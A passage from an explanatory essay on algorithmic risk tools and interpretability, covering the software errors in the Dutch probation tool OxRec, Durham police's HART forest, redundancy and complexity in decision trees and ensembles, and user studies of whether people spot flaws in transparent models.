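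The weighting may affect whether most of the wrong scores were too low. Of the 15,401 people in the validation sample, 41% were non-prisoners, whose scores the swap would have raised. Only 13% were prisoners who had served six months or more, whose scores it would have lowered. Nearly all the rest were short-term prisoners, whose scores it would not have changed. If the service's current clients are similar, the swap raised about three times as many scores as it lowered. The wrong drug weight and the missing illness input lowered scores, but the first has a small effect and the second concerns few people. Running the correct formula on the service's stored answers would settle the question.

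The Inspectorate's statement that OxRec never gave a correct prediction also depends on what counts as correct. OxRec gave a prisoner who had served three months and did not misuse drugs exactly the general-reoffending risk that the published Dutch formula produces. The Inspectorate counts that score as wrong because the formula assigns everyone a fraction of an immigrant background.

Seena Fazel, one of the developers, thinks the Inspectorate overstated the effect. He told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that a simulation of 100,000 people showed an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 percent. Both results could be right if his average lets overestimates offset underestimates, since it could then be close to zero even though many people were in the wrong category. The article does not give enough detail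 to tell whether he calculated it that way.

No one knows how much the errors affected sentencing, and the Inspectorate did not study it. It found that officers' final judgment agreed with OxRec's category in 78% of cases, though many officers might have reached the same judgment without it. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, whose work the Inspectorate cites, found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal record influenced that judgment most.

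### Who could have noticed?

The validation study could not have revealed the software errors, because Fazel and colleagues ran their own copy of the formula on data from 2011 and 2012, before the service's version was in use. The service did not validate OxRec again in the years that followed.

The Inspectorate found that no person or committee in the service was responsible for the risk tools, that knowledge about them was scattered across the three organizations, and that the software tests were inadequate. A tester who calculated one non-prisoner's case by hand would have found the swap, because with T at 0 the software returned 55.5% instead of 43.9%.

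Probation officers saw more OxRec scores than anyone else, but the software showed them only the percentages and the category. Without seeing the weights, they could not tell which answers had produced a high score or notice that one weight was wrong. They also had little chance to learn from experience, because officers often do not find out whether a client reoffends. Their training did little to encourage them to doubt the scores. In an internal podcast, the service told officers their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin.

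The same officers use three points-based tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses. For these, the software shows how many points each answer earned, and officers take a course of about six months that covers the tools in detail. The Inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculates the three scores, although the software does not combine them as the manuals require. Visible points may have helped, since an officer can add them up. But whole-number points are also easier to program than two exponential formulas, so this comparison can't show that visibility prevented errors.

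Judges saw the scores too. The Inspectorate found 97 published rulings that mention an OxRec estimate, always for general reoffending, where the errors were larger. The total is higher because Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings. Most of the 97 gave just the risk category. A defense lawyer could in principle have checked a client's score, but would have needed all 13 answers, both papers and a reason to suspect that the software did not follow the papers.

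### The critic who read the publication

In 2020 one outsider, Maastricht University law professor Gijs van Dijck, closely examined the research behind OxRec and published a critique in the law journal *Nederlands Juristenblad*. According to Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*, he concluded that the tool was usable only by those willing to accept wide margins of error, and that it could create or reinforce unequal treatment. He advised the Netherlands to stop using it for the time being. He mainly criticized the neighborhood score. Because some neighborhoods have many residents with a migration background, the score could act as a proxy for ethnicity, which the service had deliberately left out.

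The service replied in the same journal, in an article written with Fazel, that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighborhood score changed the probabilities by only 0 to 2 percent on average. Leaving out ethnicity does not answer the objection, because a proxy can stand in for a characteristic that the formula omits. The score's small effect also weakens the case for keeping it. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighborhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality and accepts them only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions. The Inspectorate found that the service had not met these conditions and had taken no steps since 2020 to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination.

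Van Dijck's critique shows that disclosure can work. He raised a serious question after reading what the developers had published, and six years later the Inspectorate largely agreed with him. But the published formulas and drug weight were correct, so he would have needed the service's code to find the software errors.

In *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (Van Nispen and Dekker, 2020), a written exchange prompted by the critique, the member of parliament Van Nispen asked how much insight the service itself had into the source code. Dekker, the minister responsible, answered that the service did have insight into the algorithm, because the developers had worked transparently and had published peer-reviewed papers that everyone could read. This was true of the model, but the software had by then been using the wrong formulas for more than two years,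 and Dekker gave no indication that anyone had compared the software with the published model.

### Replies and repairs

The Inspectorate examined OxRec because it began supervising algorithms in 2025 and chose the probation service for its first investigation. It warned the service's directors that July.

Fazel replied that the errors arose in the local software and that the original developers had no part in them. The Inspectorate's findings are consistent with this. He also rejected the claim that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, since his team had revised it for the Netherlands. Both sides are partly right, because the baseline risks are Dutch but the relative sizes of the weights still come from the Swedish data. He said that leaving out severe mental illness could hardly matter, since at most 3 percent of people in comparable groups have such a condition. This is true of the average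 score, but the Inspectorate was concerned about the scores of the people who do have one.

Jessica Westerik, director of the largest of the three organizations, called the findings "very confrontational", Dutch News reported in *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). She could not rule out that someone had left prison too early or received a longer sentence because of the errors, but thought it very unlikely. She also said that the service had taken the 2020 warning very seriously and had enough scientific evidence that neighborhood and income were relevant. Both may well help predict reoffending, but a predictive input can still be a proxy for ethnicity.

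The state secretary for justice wrote in a letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), that no one can establish afterwards whether officers would have given different advice without the errors, because no one can reconstruct a human judgment. His successor, Van Bruggen, later answered "no" when asked whether there were known cases of people wrongly punished more heavily, in *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026). He referred to the same letter, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that there were none.

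The service corrected the swap in autumn 2025 but kept using OxRec until February 12, 2026, the day the Inspectorate's findings became public. At the usual rate, officers would have used it about 25,000 times between the July warning and that date. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026), Van Bruggen attributed the delay to the time needed to prepare new working arrangements for officers.

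The ministry's letter mentions a few adjustments to the software but specifies only the swap. If the service corrected the swap but left the six-month rule unchanged, it would have applied the wrong formula to short-term prisoners from that autumn until the pause, after previously applying the right one.

In December 2025 the service also listed OxRec in the national algorithm register, as it had promised. The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry, last changed on December 15, lists the tool as "in use". It describes the choice of weights as scientifically based and mentions that the service is repeating the Dutch validation. It does not mention the faults, which the service had by then known about for five months. The Algorithm Register's *Addiction rehabilitation foundation GGZ* page shows that the addiction probation foundation, one of the three organizations,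 changed its own entry to "in development" on February 11, the day before the pause.

The service wants to bring OxRec back. It has promised to verify the whole software implementation first and to investigate whether the neighborhood and income inputs discriminate. It is also examining whether the EU's AI Act applies to the tool, a question Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues discuss in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*. Van Bruggen said in March 2026 that he expected to report to parliament on the repairs that autumn.

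## How large are models of the transparent kinds, and how long would one take to read?

OxRec has 13 inputs, so someone can read its formula carefully in a few minutes. Other models have parts that are just as easy to read, but far too many of them.

A decision tree of depth d (at most d splits on any path) can have up to 2^d − 1 splits and 2^d leaves. Each extra level roughly doubles the maximum, from 15 splits at depth 4 to 1,023 at depth 10. In an ensemble, these maximums are multiplied by the number of trees. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a gradient-boosted model with 200 trees of depth 4, which can have up to 3,000 splits.

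The times below assume a person spends five seconds on each weight or split. That is long enough to read "under 21 at first arrest?" but not to decide whether the question belongs there, so real inspection would take longer.

| Model | Weights or splits | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical formula with ten inputs | 11, with the intercept | 55 seconds |
| One tree of depth 4 | 15 | 75 seconds |
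| One tree of depth 10 | 1,023 | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 200 trees of depth 4 | 3,000 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| HART, a police random forest | 4.2 million | 5,800 hours |

### The Durham police forest

HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, belonged to Durham Constabulary, a police force in northeast England. It predicted whether someone under arrest would commit a serious offense within two years (high risk), only a less serious one (moderate) or none (low). *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) explains that the model had 34 inputs and 509 trees, and that its developers fitted it to about 104,000 custody events. Each tree voted for one category, and the category with the most votes became the forecast.

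*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) puts the HART forest at more than 4.2 million decision points, and UKAuthority's *HART system to assess risk of new offending* gives the same figure alongside the count of 509 trees. These numbers imply about 8,250 decision points per tree, which requires at least 14 levels, and roughly 13 custody events per leaf. Random forests often grow trees that deep, so the two numbers are consistent.

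At five seconds each, reading every decision point once would take nearly three years of eight-hour working days. Following a single forecast would take about nine hours if the trees were evenly balanced, because each suspect would pass through about 13 decision points in each of 509 trees, or some 6,600 in all. Oswald and colleagues, who include one of HART's developers, wrote that the force could publish all the details but that they "would require a huge amount of time and effort to fully understand."

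Custody officers used the forecasts to help decide who could join Checkpoint, a program that let moderate-risk suspects avoid prosecution if they completed it. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, HART assessed 12,200 people 22,265 times, although the campaign group's breakdown by risk level adds up to 22,665.

The force did test the forest, which didn't require anyone to read its trees. Urwin ran 14,882 custody events from 2013 through it and compared the forecasts with what people went on to do. The forecasts were right 62.8% of the time, below the developers' estimate of 68.5%. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) describes a later pilot in which HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%.

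With three categories, random guessing would have been right a third of the time, not half the time as Fair Trials implies by comparing 53.8% to flipping a coin. Calling everyone moderate risk is a tougher comparison, since it would have been right for 48.5% of the cases the developers used to build the forest. HART's developers had also set it up to avoid rating dangerous people as low risk, which somewhat reduced its overall accuracy. Still, its 4.2 million decision points seem to have made it only slightly more accurate than an experienced officer.

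Thompson reports that Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet ethical and legal requirements. Fair Trials says Durham stopped using it in 2021.

### Does a forest count as interpretable?

The force described HART as giving "consistent and transparent decision support", according to UKAuthority. This is partly justified, because each split is a plain question about a suspect's age, postcode or record, and counting votes is simple arithmetic. Analysts can also summarize a forest without reading it. Urwin reproduces two plots that show how a suspect's current age and age at first offense affect the high-risk forecast on average. But an average can hide groups for whom the effect differs, and Urwin acknowledges that explaining to non-specialists how machine-learning models reach their results is getting harder.

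Most researchers, including Rudin, don't count forests as transparent. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, point out that a person can trace a decision through one tree but not in the same direct way through an ensemble. By Rudin's definition, a forest like HART would be a black box even if the police had printed every split, because no human could understand the whole model.

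The number of trees is a poor way to separate readable models from unreadable ones. An ensemble of three small trees is easier to read than many models made of one tree. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) includes a single tree with 9,969 splits and leaves and paths up to 60 levels deep, which hardly anyone would read to the end.

### Tests that make no difference

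Even a short path through a tree can mislead its reader. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has an unpaid debt or an income below $5,000. As a tree, the rule might look like this:

- Does the applicant have an unpaid debt? If yes, refuse.
- If no, is the applicant's income below $5,000? If yes, refuse. If no, approve.

An applicant with no debts and an income of $4,000 follows the path "no unpaid debt, income below $5,000" to a refusal. The debt condition is irrelevant because the lender refuses everyone with an income that low. Someone who took the path as an explanation might think that having no debt had counted against the applicant. If the tree asked about income first, the same problem would arise for applicants with debts and a good income. The irrelevant condition is an unintended result of the tree's structure, but Zhong and colleagues' method adds this kind of padding to explanations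 deliberately.

Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, once gave decision trees an "A+" for interpretability. In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) quote that grade and then show how easily redundant tests arise. They used software from the company Interpretable AI to fit a tree to a well-known teaching example about whether the weather suits tennis. One of the tree's three paths predicts play when the humidity is high and the outlook is overcast, but the tree predicts play on every overcast day, so the humidity test on that path is redundant.

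Their later paper proves that such redundancy can be arbitrarily large. If any one of m conditions is enough for a refusal, every tree that applies the rule correctly has a path with m tests, although one of them is enough to justify the refusal. With ten grounds for refusal, the longest path to a refusal tests nine that don't apply to the applicant before it reaches the one that does.

Software can find the redundant tests on a path with a simple procedure. It ignores one test and checks whether a leaf with a different prediction has become reachable. If none has, the test was redundant, and the software leaves it out and tries the next. Izza and colleagues ran this on trees that two programs grew from 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths contained a redundant test in trees from Interpretable AI's program, and 46.9% did in trees from an older program, ITI. Among trees that other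 researchers had published as examples of optimal sparse trees, the share was between 55% and 75%. One of those trees had a path with five tests, of which only two mattered. Checking a whole tree took less than a third of a second on average.

Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not in general regard decision trees as interpretable, if that means giving short explanations. This conclusion is too strong for someone inspecting the model. The prediction at the end of a redundant path is still correct, and every split in the tree may be needed. A reader comparing the lender's tree with its written policy would find that they match. The redundancy matters most when someone uses a path to explain a decision to the person affected, or to judge which inputs drive the model.

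### The shortest reason

A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the model's output whatever the other inputs are. Removing unneeded inputs one at a time leaves a reason with nothing superfluous in it, but a different and shorter reason may exist. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), by Barceló and colleagues, compares how hard it is to find the shortest sufficient reason in different kinds of model.

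For a linear model, there is a shortcut to finding the fewest facts that guarantee a prediction. On the sleep apnea score, a total above 1 is a positive screen. A 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. His total would drop by 6 if he were female, by 4 if he were under 60, by 4 without high blood pressure and by 2 with a lower index. The shortcut is to fix these facts one at a time, starting with the largest drop, and let the rest take whatever values lower the total most. With only his sex fixed, the total could fall to 0. With his age fixed too, it can't fall below 4. Being male and at least 60 is therefore enough for a positive screen, and no single fact would be.

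The shortcut works because each input in a linear model adds the same amount regardless of the others. In a tree, an input may be decisive on one branch and absent from the next, so the inputs can't be ranked this way. Barceló and colleagues show that finding the shortest reason for a tree's output is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For neural networks, the problem belongs to a class they believe is harder still.

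Bassan and colleagues extend the comparison to ensembles. In the table, "easy" means the computing time grows manageably with the size of the model, and "hard" means it probably doesn't.

| Question about one output | Linear model | Single tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs guarantee it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the fewest inputs that would have to change to alter it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
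| What is the shortest sufficient reason? | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
| If some inputs stay fixed and the rest vary, how often does it stay the same? | Hard | Easy | Hard |

Linear models do better on the third question and trees on the fourth, so neither is more interpretable overall. The order can also change when the question is about the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that finding the smallest set of inputs that settles every output is easy for trees, while even checking whether a given set does so is hard for linear models. A linear model lists its weights openly, but some may be too small ever to affect the output. If a score gives 4, 4 and 1 points and flags totals above 3, the one-point item never changes the result. A reader can't spot such items at a glance in a score with fifty uneven weights.

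Bassan and colleagues found that reducing the number of trees in an ensemble makes several of these questions easy, but shrinking the trees does not. Three trees with 16 leaves each have at most 16³ = 4,096 combinations of leaves, which a computer can check one by one. With 200 such trees, the limit is 16²⁰⁰. An ensemble of linear models is hard to analyze even when it contains only two.

These theorems describe how difficulty grows in the worst case. A model with ten yes-or-no inputs has only 1,024 cases, so software can answer any of these questions by checking every case. The theorems also describe difficulty for computers, and a question that is easy for a computer may still be tedious for a person.

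### Can a much smaller model do the job?

Rudin argues that large models are often unnecessary because, for many datasets, a large number of different models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Her example is the short rule list for predicting arrest, which had error rates similar to those of the far larger COMPAS on data from one Florida county. Her argument doesn't guarantee that a small model exists, so developers have to look for one in each case.

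Krishnamoorthy found direct evidence of such interchangeable models. Refitting the same method to different parts of a breast cancer dataset produced rules that used different measurements to pick out almost exactly the same patients. The patients selected by one pair of rules overlapped by 98.7%, although one rule used the variation in the radius of cell nuclei and the other used the variation in their area. This supports Rudin but also complicates inspection, since a reader who approves a rule because its inputs make medical sense might just as readily have approved a rival rule with different inputs.

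Searching much harder for a good tree can produce a small model. Izza and colleagues limited Interpretable AI's program to six levels, and on some datasets its trees were both smaller and more accurate than ITI's. On census data about income, a tree with 83 splits and leaves was right 78% of the time, against 73% for an ITI tree with 509. On thyroid data, the figures were 97% with 61 splits and leaves, against 93% with 222. The search took 70 seconds per dataset on average, while ITI usually finished in a fraction of a second. But the small trees did badly when there were many categories. For recognizing the 26 letters of the alphabet, a tree with 64 leaves, fewer than three per letter, was right only 58% of the time.

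Another way is to merge a forest into one tree that gives the same answer for every possible input. The simplest method attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, and writes the forest's vote at the end of each path. Two trees with 16 leaves each produce up to 256 leaves this way, and five can produce more than a million. Software can often prune a large share of them, because some paths are impossible, such as those that require a person to be both under 21 and over 40, and many neighboring leaves give the same answer. Merging keeps the forest's accuracy, but it can't simplify predictions that depend on thousands of distinctions.

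Krishnamoorthy's own method keeps an ensemble but grows at most ten trees and allows each original input in only one of them. In the large boosted model from his example, by contrast, one measurement from a heart tracing might appear in 30 trees with 15 different cutoffs. After growing the trees, his method discards the numbers in the leaves and fits a sparse linear model that gives each leaf a new weight, often zero. A prediction is the sum of one leaf weight from each tree and a few separate terms.

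He tested it on 12 datasets, mostly medical, and counted the conditions a person would have to read in each complete model. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the illness above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The reading times again assume five seconds per condition.

| Method | Mean AUC | Mean conditions | Median conditions | Time to read the mean |
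|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthy's restricted ensemble | 0.830 | 72 | 37 | 6 minutes |
| RuleFit (a weighted sum of rules) | 0.831 | 78 | 68 | 6.5 minutes |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.838 | 1,773 | 1,034 | 2.5 hours |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 | 4,844 | 12 hours |
| EBM (a GAM with some paired inputs) | 0.853 | 13,597 | 514 | 19 hours |

The restricted ensemble cut the reading time from hours to minutes, and its AUC was less than one point below that of the large ensembles. RuleFit, from 2008, had about the same reading time and AUC, although dozens of its overlapping rules can apply to the same patient.

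The GAM, which is supposed to be interpretable, was the most accurate method but had the most conditions. Its mean is high mainly because it needed 145,155 conditions for one dataset with 178 inputs. The count also overstates how hard a GAM is to read, because it treats every step of a curve as a separate condition, while a person looking at a plot sees the whole curve at once.

Small models were less accurate. The restricted ensemble scored below XGBoost on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other, and it scored below the GAM on 10. These differences were statistically significant, and some were large. For survival with hepatitis, the restricted ensemble had an AUC of 0.790 and the random forest 0.868, which means they ranked 21% and 13% of patient pairs wrongly. Eleven of the datasets had fewer than 600 cases, which leaves little chance that large models will detect the subtle patterns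 that might justify their size.

Some of the 72 conditions are hard to understand because they multiply two inputs together. One rule for heart disease requires a patient's resting blood pressure, multiplied by the code number for a heart test result, to exceed 290. A cardiologist can read that in five seconds but would struggle to say whether 290 is a sensible cutoff. Without computed inputs of this kind, the method needed only 62 conditions on average, but its mean AUC fell to 0.819.

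## When people study a transparent model, do they notice its mistakes?

Krishnamoorthy's smaller models take about six minutes to read, but a reader may still miss their mistakes. Researchers have tested this by giving people small models and asking them to work out the output, judge a prediction or interpret a plot with a planted problem in it. Most participants were members of the public doing a short task for a few dollars, but some were data scientists or graduate students.

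### Three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They recruited US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and registered their hypotheses beforehand so that they couldn't revise them to fit the results.

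In the first experiment, 1,250 people earned $2.50 each for estimating the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most of them had help from a linear model. One version used two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then applying a fixed adjustment. The other version kept those weights and used six more inputs, such as the distance to the subway. With each version, some people could see the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. A fifth group had no model.

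Both versions of the model gave the same price, after rounding, for the ordinary apartments in the test, and everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Any difference between the groups that had a model therefore came from how the model looked on the screen.

After practicing on ten apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments, from the version published in 2021:

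| | Two inputs, weights visible | Eight inputs, weights visible | Two inputs, weights hidden | Eight inputs, weights hidden | No model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | $132,000 | $261,000 | $206,000 | $239,000 | – |
| Gap between own estimate and the model's | $155,000 | $164,000 | $144,000 | $151,000 | – |
| Error in estimating the actual price | $233,000 | $248,000 | $232,000 | $234,000 | $331,000 |

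People who saw two weights predicted the model's output much better than anyone else, so transparency helped with what Lipton calls simulatability. People who saw eight weights did worst. Few people will add up eight terms for every apartment to earn $2.50, even though anyone can. Having a model made people's own estimates $80,000 to $100,000 more accurate, and which version they saw hardly mattered.

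The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a bad prediction. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the model adds $350,000 per bathroom however small the apartment is, the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. The researchers expected people who could see the weights to be better at spotting this. Instead, those people stayed closer to the inflated prediction, estimating about $1.43 million on average, compared with about $1.31 million for people who couldn't see the weights.

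The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no actual selling price. The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the model overpriced it too. Here too, seeing the weights made people's estimates less accurate, and the group with no model made the most accurate estimates. A second experiment, in which 750 people saw prices cut to a tenth to match the rest of the country, gave similar results.

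The researchers acknowledge that a low estimate doesn't prove that someone understood the mistake. Some participants may simply have distrusted the model. But on the ordinary apartments, people who saw the weights didn't follow the model's predictions more closely than the others did, so a general difference in trust can't easily explain the results for the unusual apartment.

### Why the weights may have got in the way

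The researchers suggest two reasons. One is information overload. People who saw a column of weights on the screen may have paid less attention to the apartment and overlooked its strange layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen or written down. People who could see the weights guessed the model's high price more accurately, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the weights wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower price and had a lower anchor.

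In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, visible weights made no significant difference on either unusual apartment. This result fits both explanations, since people had already looked at each apartment without distraction and were revising their own first estimates.

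The fourth experiment separated the two. Its 800 participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. Half of them saw a red message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms in the unusual apartments. The researchers also added an even stranger apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The model overpriced both, so lower estimates from participants are better.

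| Average estimate | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, with warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, with warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights again gave estimates about $110,000 closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole explanation. With the warning, the difference disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer statistically significant for the smaller one. The warning also helped people who couldn't see the weights, so they must have been overlooking the layout too, though less often.

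Overload is therefore the better supported explanation, but the researchers didn't record where people looked or what they were thinking. Visible weights might also make a high price seem justified, since anyone can see where it came from. The first experiment provides a little evidence for this. People who saw the two weights reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, than people with the hidden eight-input version. The second experiment found no significant difference.

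These participants were lay people with a few minutes per task, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the formula. The visible weights were very useful to the researchers, whose position was closer to an auditor's. They designed the unusual apartments after reading the formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They note that this analysis would have been harder with a black box.

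An auditor who studies a formula on its own, with time to think about each weight, should be able to do the same. The participants were more like loan officers or probation officers, who see a case and a score together and have to decide about the case. For these users, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest software that flags unusual cases or asks for the person's own judgment before showing the model's. They also suggest hiding the weights until someone asks for them, which wouldn't hinder an auditor.

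Some people may also see mistakes that aren't there. The eight-input model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms because it already included bedrooms and bathrooms as separate inputs. The 2021 version suggests that participants may have taken this for an error and trusted the model less. The positive weight for flu vaccination in Lipton's example could be misread in the same way.

### Working through a model by hand

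Checking a single score takes less judgment than assessing a formula, but it does require getting the calculation right. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) imagined a defense lawyer who wants to verify a client's risk score and argue how it would change if one fact were different. They paid 1,000 people $3.50 each to try both tasks on a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, then analyzed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

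The inputs were meaningless numbers with names like a and b, and no model had more than five of them. For the logistic regression and the network, the survey form showed every multiplication and addition with a blank for the result. The answer was always yes or no, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
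| Output for the original inputs | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Output after a change to one input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

The order is what most researchers would expect, but the scores are low. More than a third of people miscalculated a weighted sum of at most five inputs, even with instructions for each step. The OxRec formula has 13 inputs and two exponentials, so few defendants could check their own scores without help. The result matters much less for an auditor, who would do the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

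Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer needs to run each model, as a measure of how much work the person has to do. In one tree, a five-level path took 17 operations and a ten-level path took 32. For every kind of model, people took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Slack and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls as operations increase, but the trend was clear only for trees. The logistic regressions may have been too similar in size to show it.

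People don't always make more errors with larger models. Slack and colleagues describe six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with 150 people in each, on decision sets (collections of if-then rules). People took longer to work through more complicated sets but weren't significantly less accurate. Other work by Lage and colleagues on decision trees suggests that the best measure of readability depends on the dataset. It might be the total number of nodes for some datasets and the average path length for others. A fixed limit on the number of leaves is therefore only a rough guide to how easily people will follow a tree.

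### Rule lists are harder than they look

A rule list seems like the easiest model to read, since it is a few lines of text. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), Bastani, Kim and Bastani tested this on 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. They gave each student a rule list and a 31-node decision tree, both simplified copies of a random forest that predicts diabetes risk.

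One question required students to work out that only the first three lines of the list mattered for patients who took arthritis medication. Only 65% got it right, compared with 91% for the matching question about the tree. Across all the diabetes questions, students did better with the tree, although it was much larger than the list.

Rule lists are hard to read because each rule depends on every rule above it. The sixth rule applies only to people who met none of the first five, but it doesn't repeat those conditions, so the reader has to remember them. In a decision tree, the branches show who has already gone elsewhere. A person checking whether a rule list treats some group fairly has to start at the top and keep track of which members of the group are left.

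The comparison isn't entirely even. The tree came from the researchers' own method and the list from a rival one, and the students saw the tree as a diagram but the list as program code. The 65% and 91% come from a single pair of questions, and the students had instructions to skip any question they couldn't answer within a minute or two. An auditor with more time would probably do better, but about a third of these students misread the list even though they knew what a rule list was.

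In another part of the study, which came closer to inspection, the researchers gave the students a model that balances a pole on a moving cart. They told the students that, in theory, the model's action shouldn't depend on where the cart is, and asked whether the model satisfied this rule. Most students correctly answered that it didn't. But the researchers had told them exactly which fault to look for, an advantage that most people who read a model don't have.

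Reading the diabetes tree also led to a discovery. In one branch, for people over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a low risk for anyone with one of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The researchers asked a physician, who knew of no link between these conditions and diabetes but, after examining the tree, suggested that people with such a diagnosis had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. The data fitted this explanation, since people in this group who had not seen a doctor had a higher risk than those who had seen one once. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed preventive care might have withdrawn that care from the people it was helping.

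The researchers had noticed the odd branch, and the physician knew enough medicine to explain it. A ranking of the inputs by overall importance would not have shown the pattern, because it appeared only within one group of patients.

### Data scientists and the spike at 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), watched 11 people in machine-learning roles at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. Six had a GAM, a type of model designed to be easy to read, with one curve for each input. The other five had a gradient-boosted model and SHAP, software that estimates how much each input contributed to a complex model's prediction.

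The researchers had made sure there were problems to find. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data. Analysts often fill in missing values this way, and here the replacement made the predicted chance of a high income jump at exactly 38. Each participant answered a question related to each problem. Any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a request for more tests, counted as finding the problem.

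| Problem | Found by, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The data dated from 1994 | 10 |
| Twenty wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Missing ages had become 38 | 4 |
| Two inputs both recorded education | 3 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 |

On average, participants found about 2.5 of the six problems. They did well when the researchers' question nearly revealed the problem, such as whether a model built on 1994 data would still work. For the four problems in how the data recorded people, they succeeded in only 11 of 44 attempts (25%). They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

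Some participants noticed the spike at age 38 but convinced themselves it wasn't a problem. One participant using the GAM said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The curve accurately showed that the model treated 38-year-olds differently, but this participant took it as evidence that the model was right. Others trusted the software because it was popular and publicly available.

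The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw plots with the names of the inputs rearranged, so that the least important inputs seemed to matter most. These people had less confidence in the model, particularly if they were using the GAM. But they were not significantly less willing to deploy it, and few people in any group said they were suspicious. Overall, about two-thirds gave the model a favorable rating for deployment.

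Many participants did not understand the plots. In a GAM, the vertical axis of a single-input plot shows a score, which is the amount that input adds to the sum. Only 1.9% of participants described the score accurately, while 47.6% misunderstood it completely, often mistaking it for the model's prediction, and 43% did little more than repeat the axis label.

The survey also contains evidence in favor of interpretable models. People read the GAM's plots more accurately than SHAP's and with less mental effort. More experienced people read the plots better and were less willing to deploy the model, but experience didn't guarantee caution. One participant with two months of experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years looked at rearranged plots and saw no red flags.

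These results carry over to auditors better than the Mechanical Turk results do, because the participants had relevant training. But most participants probably saw the task as using a tool rather than finding faults. Hong and colleagues describe "model breakers", whose job is to look for problems in other people's models. Such people might have been more suspicious from the start.

### Easier to read, quicker to stop

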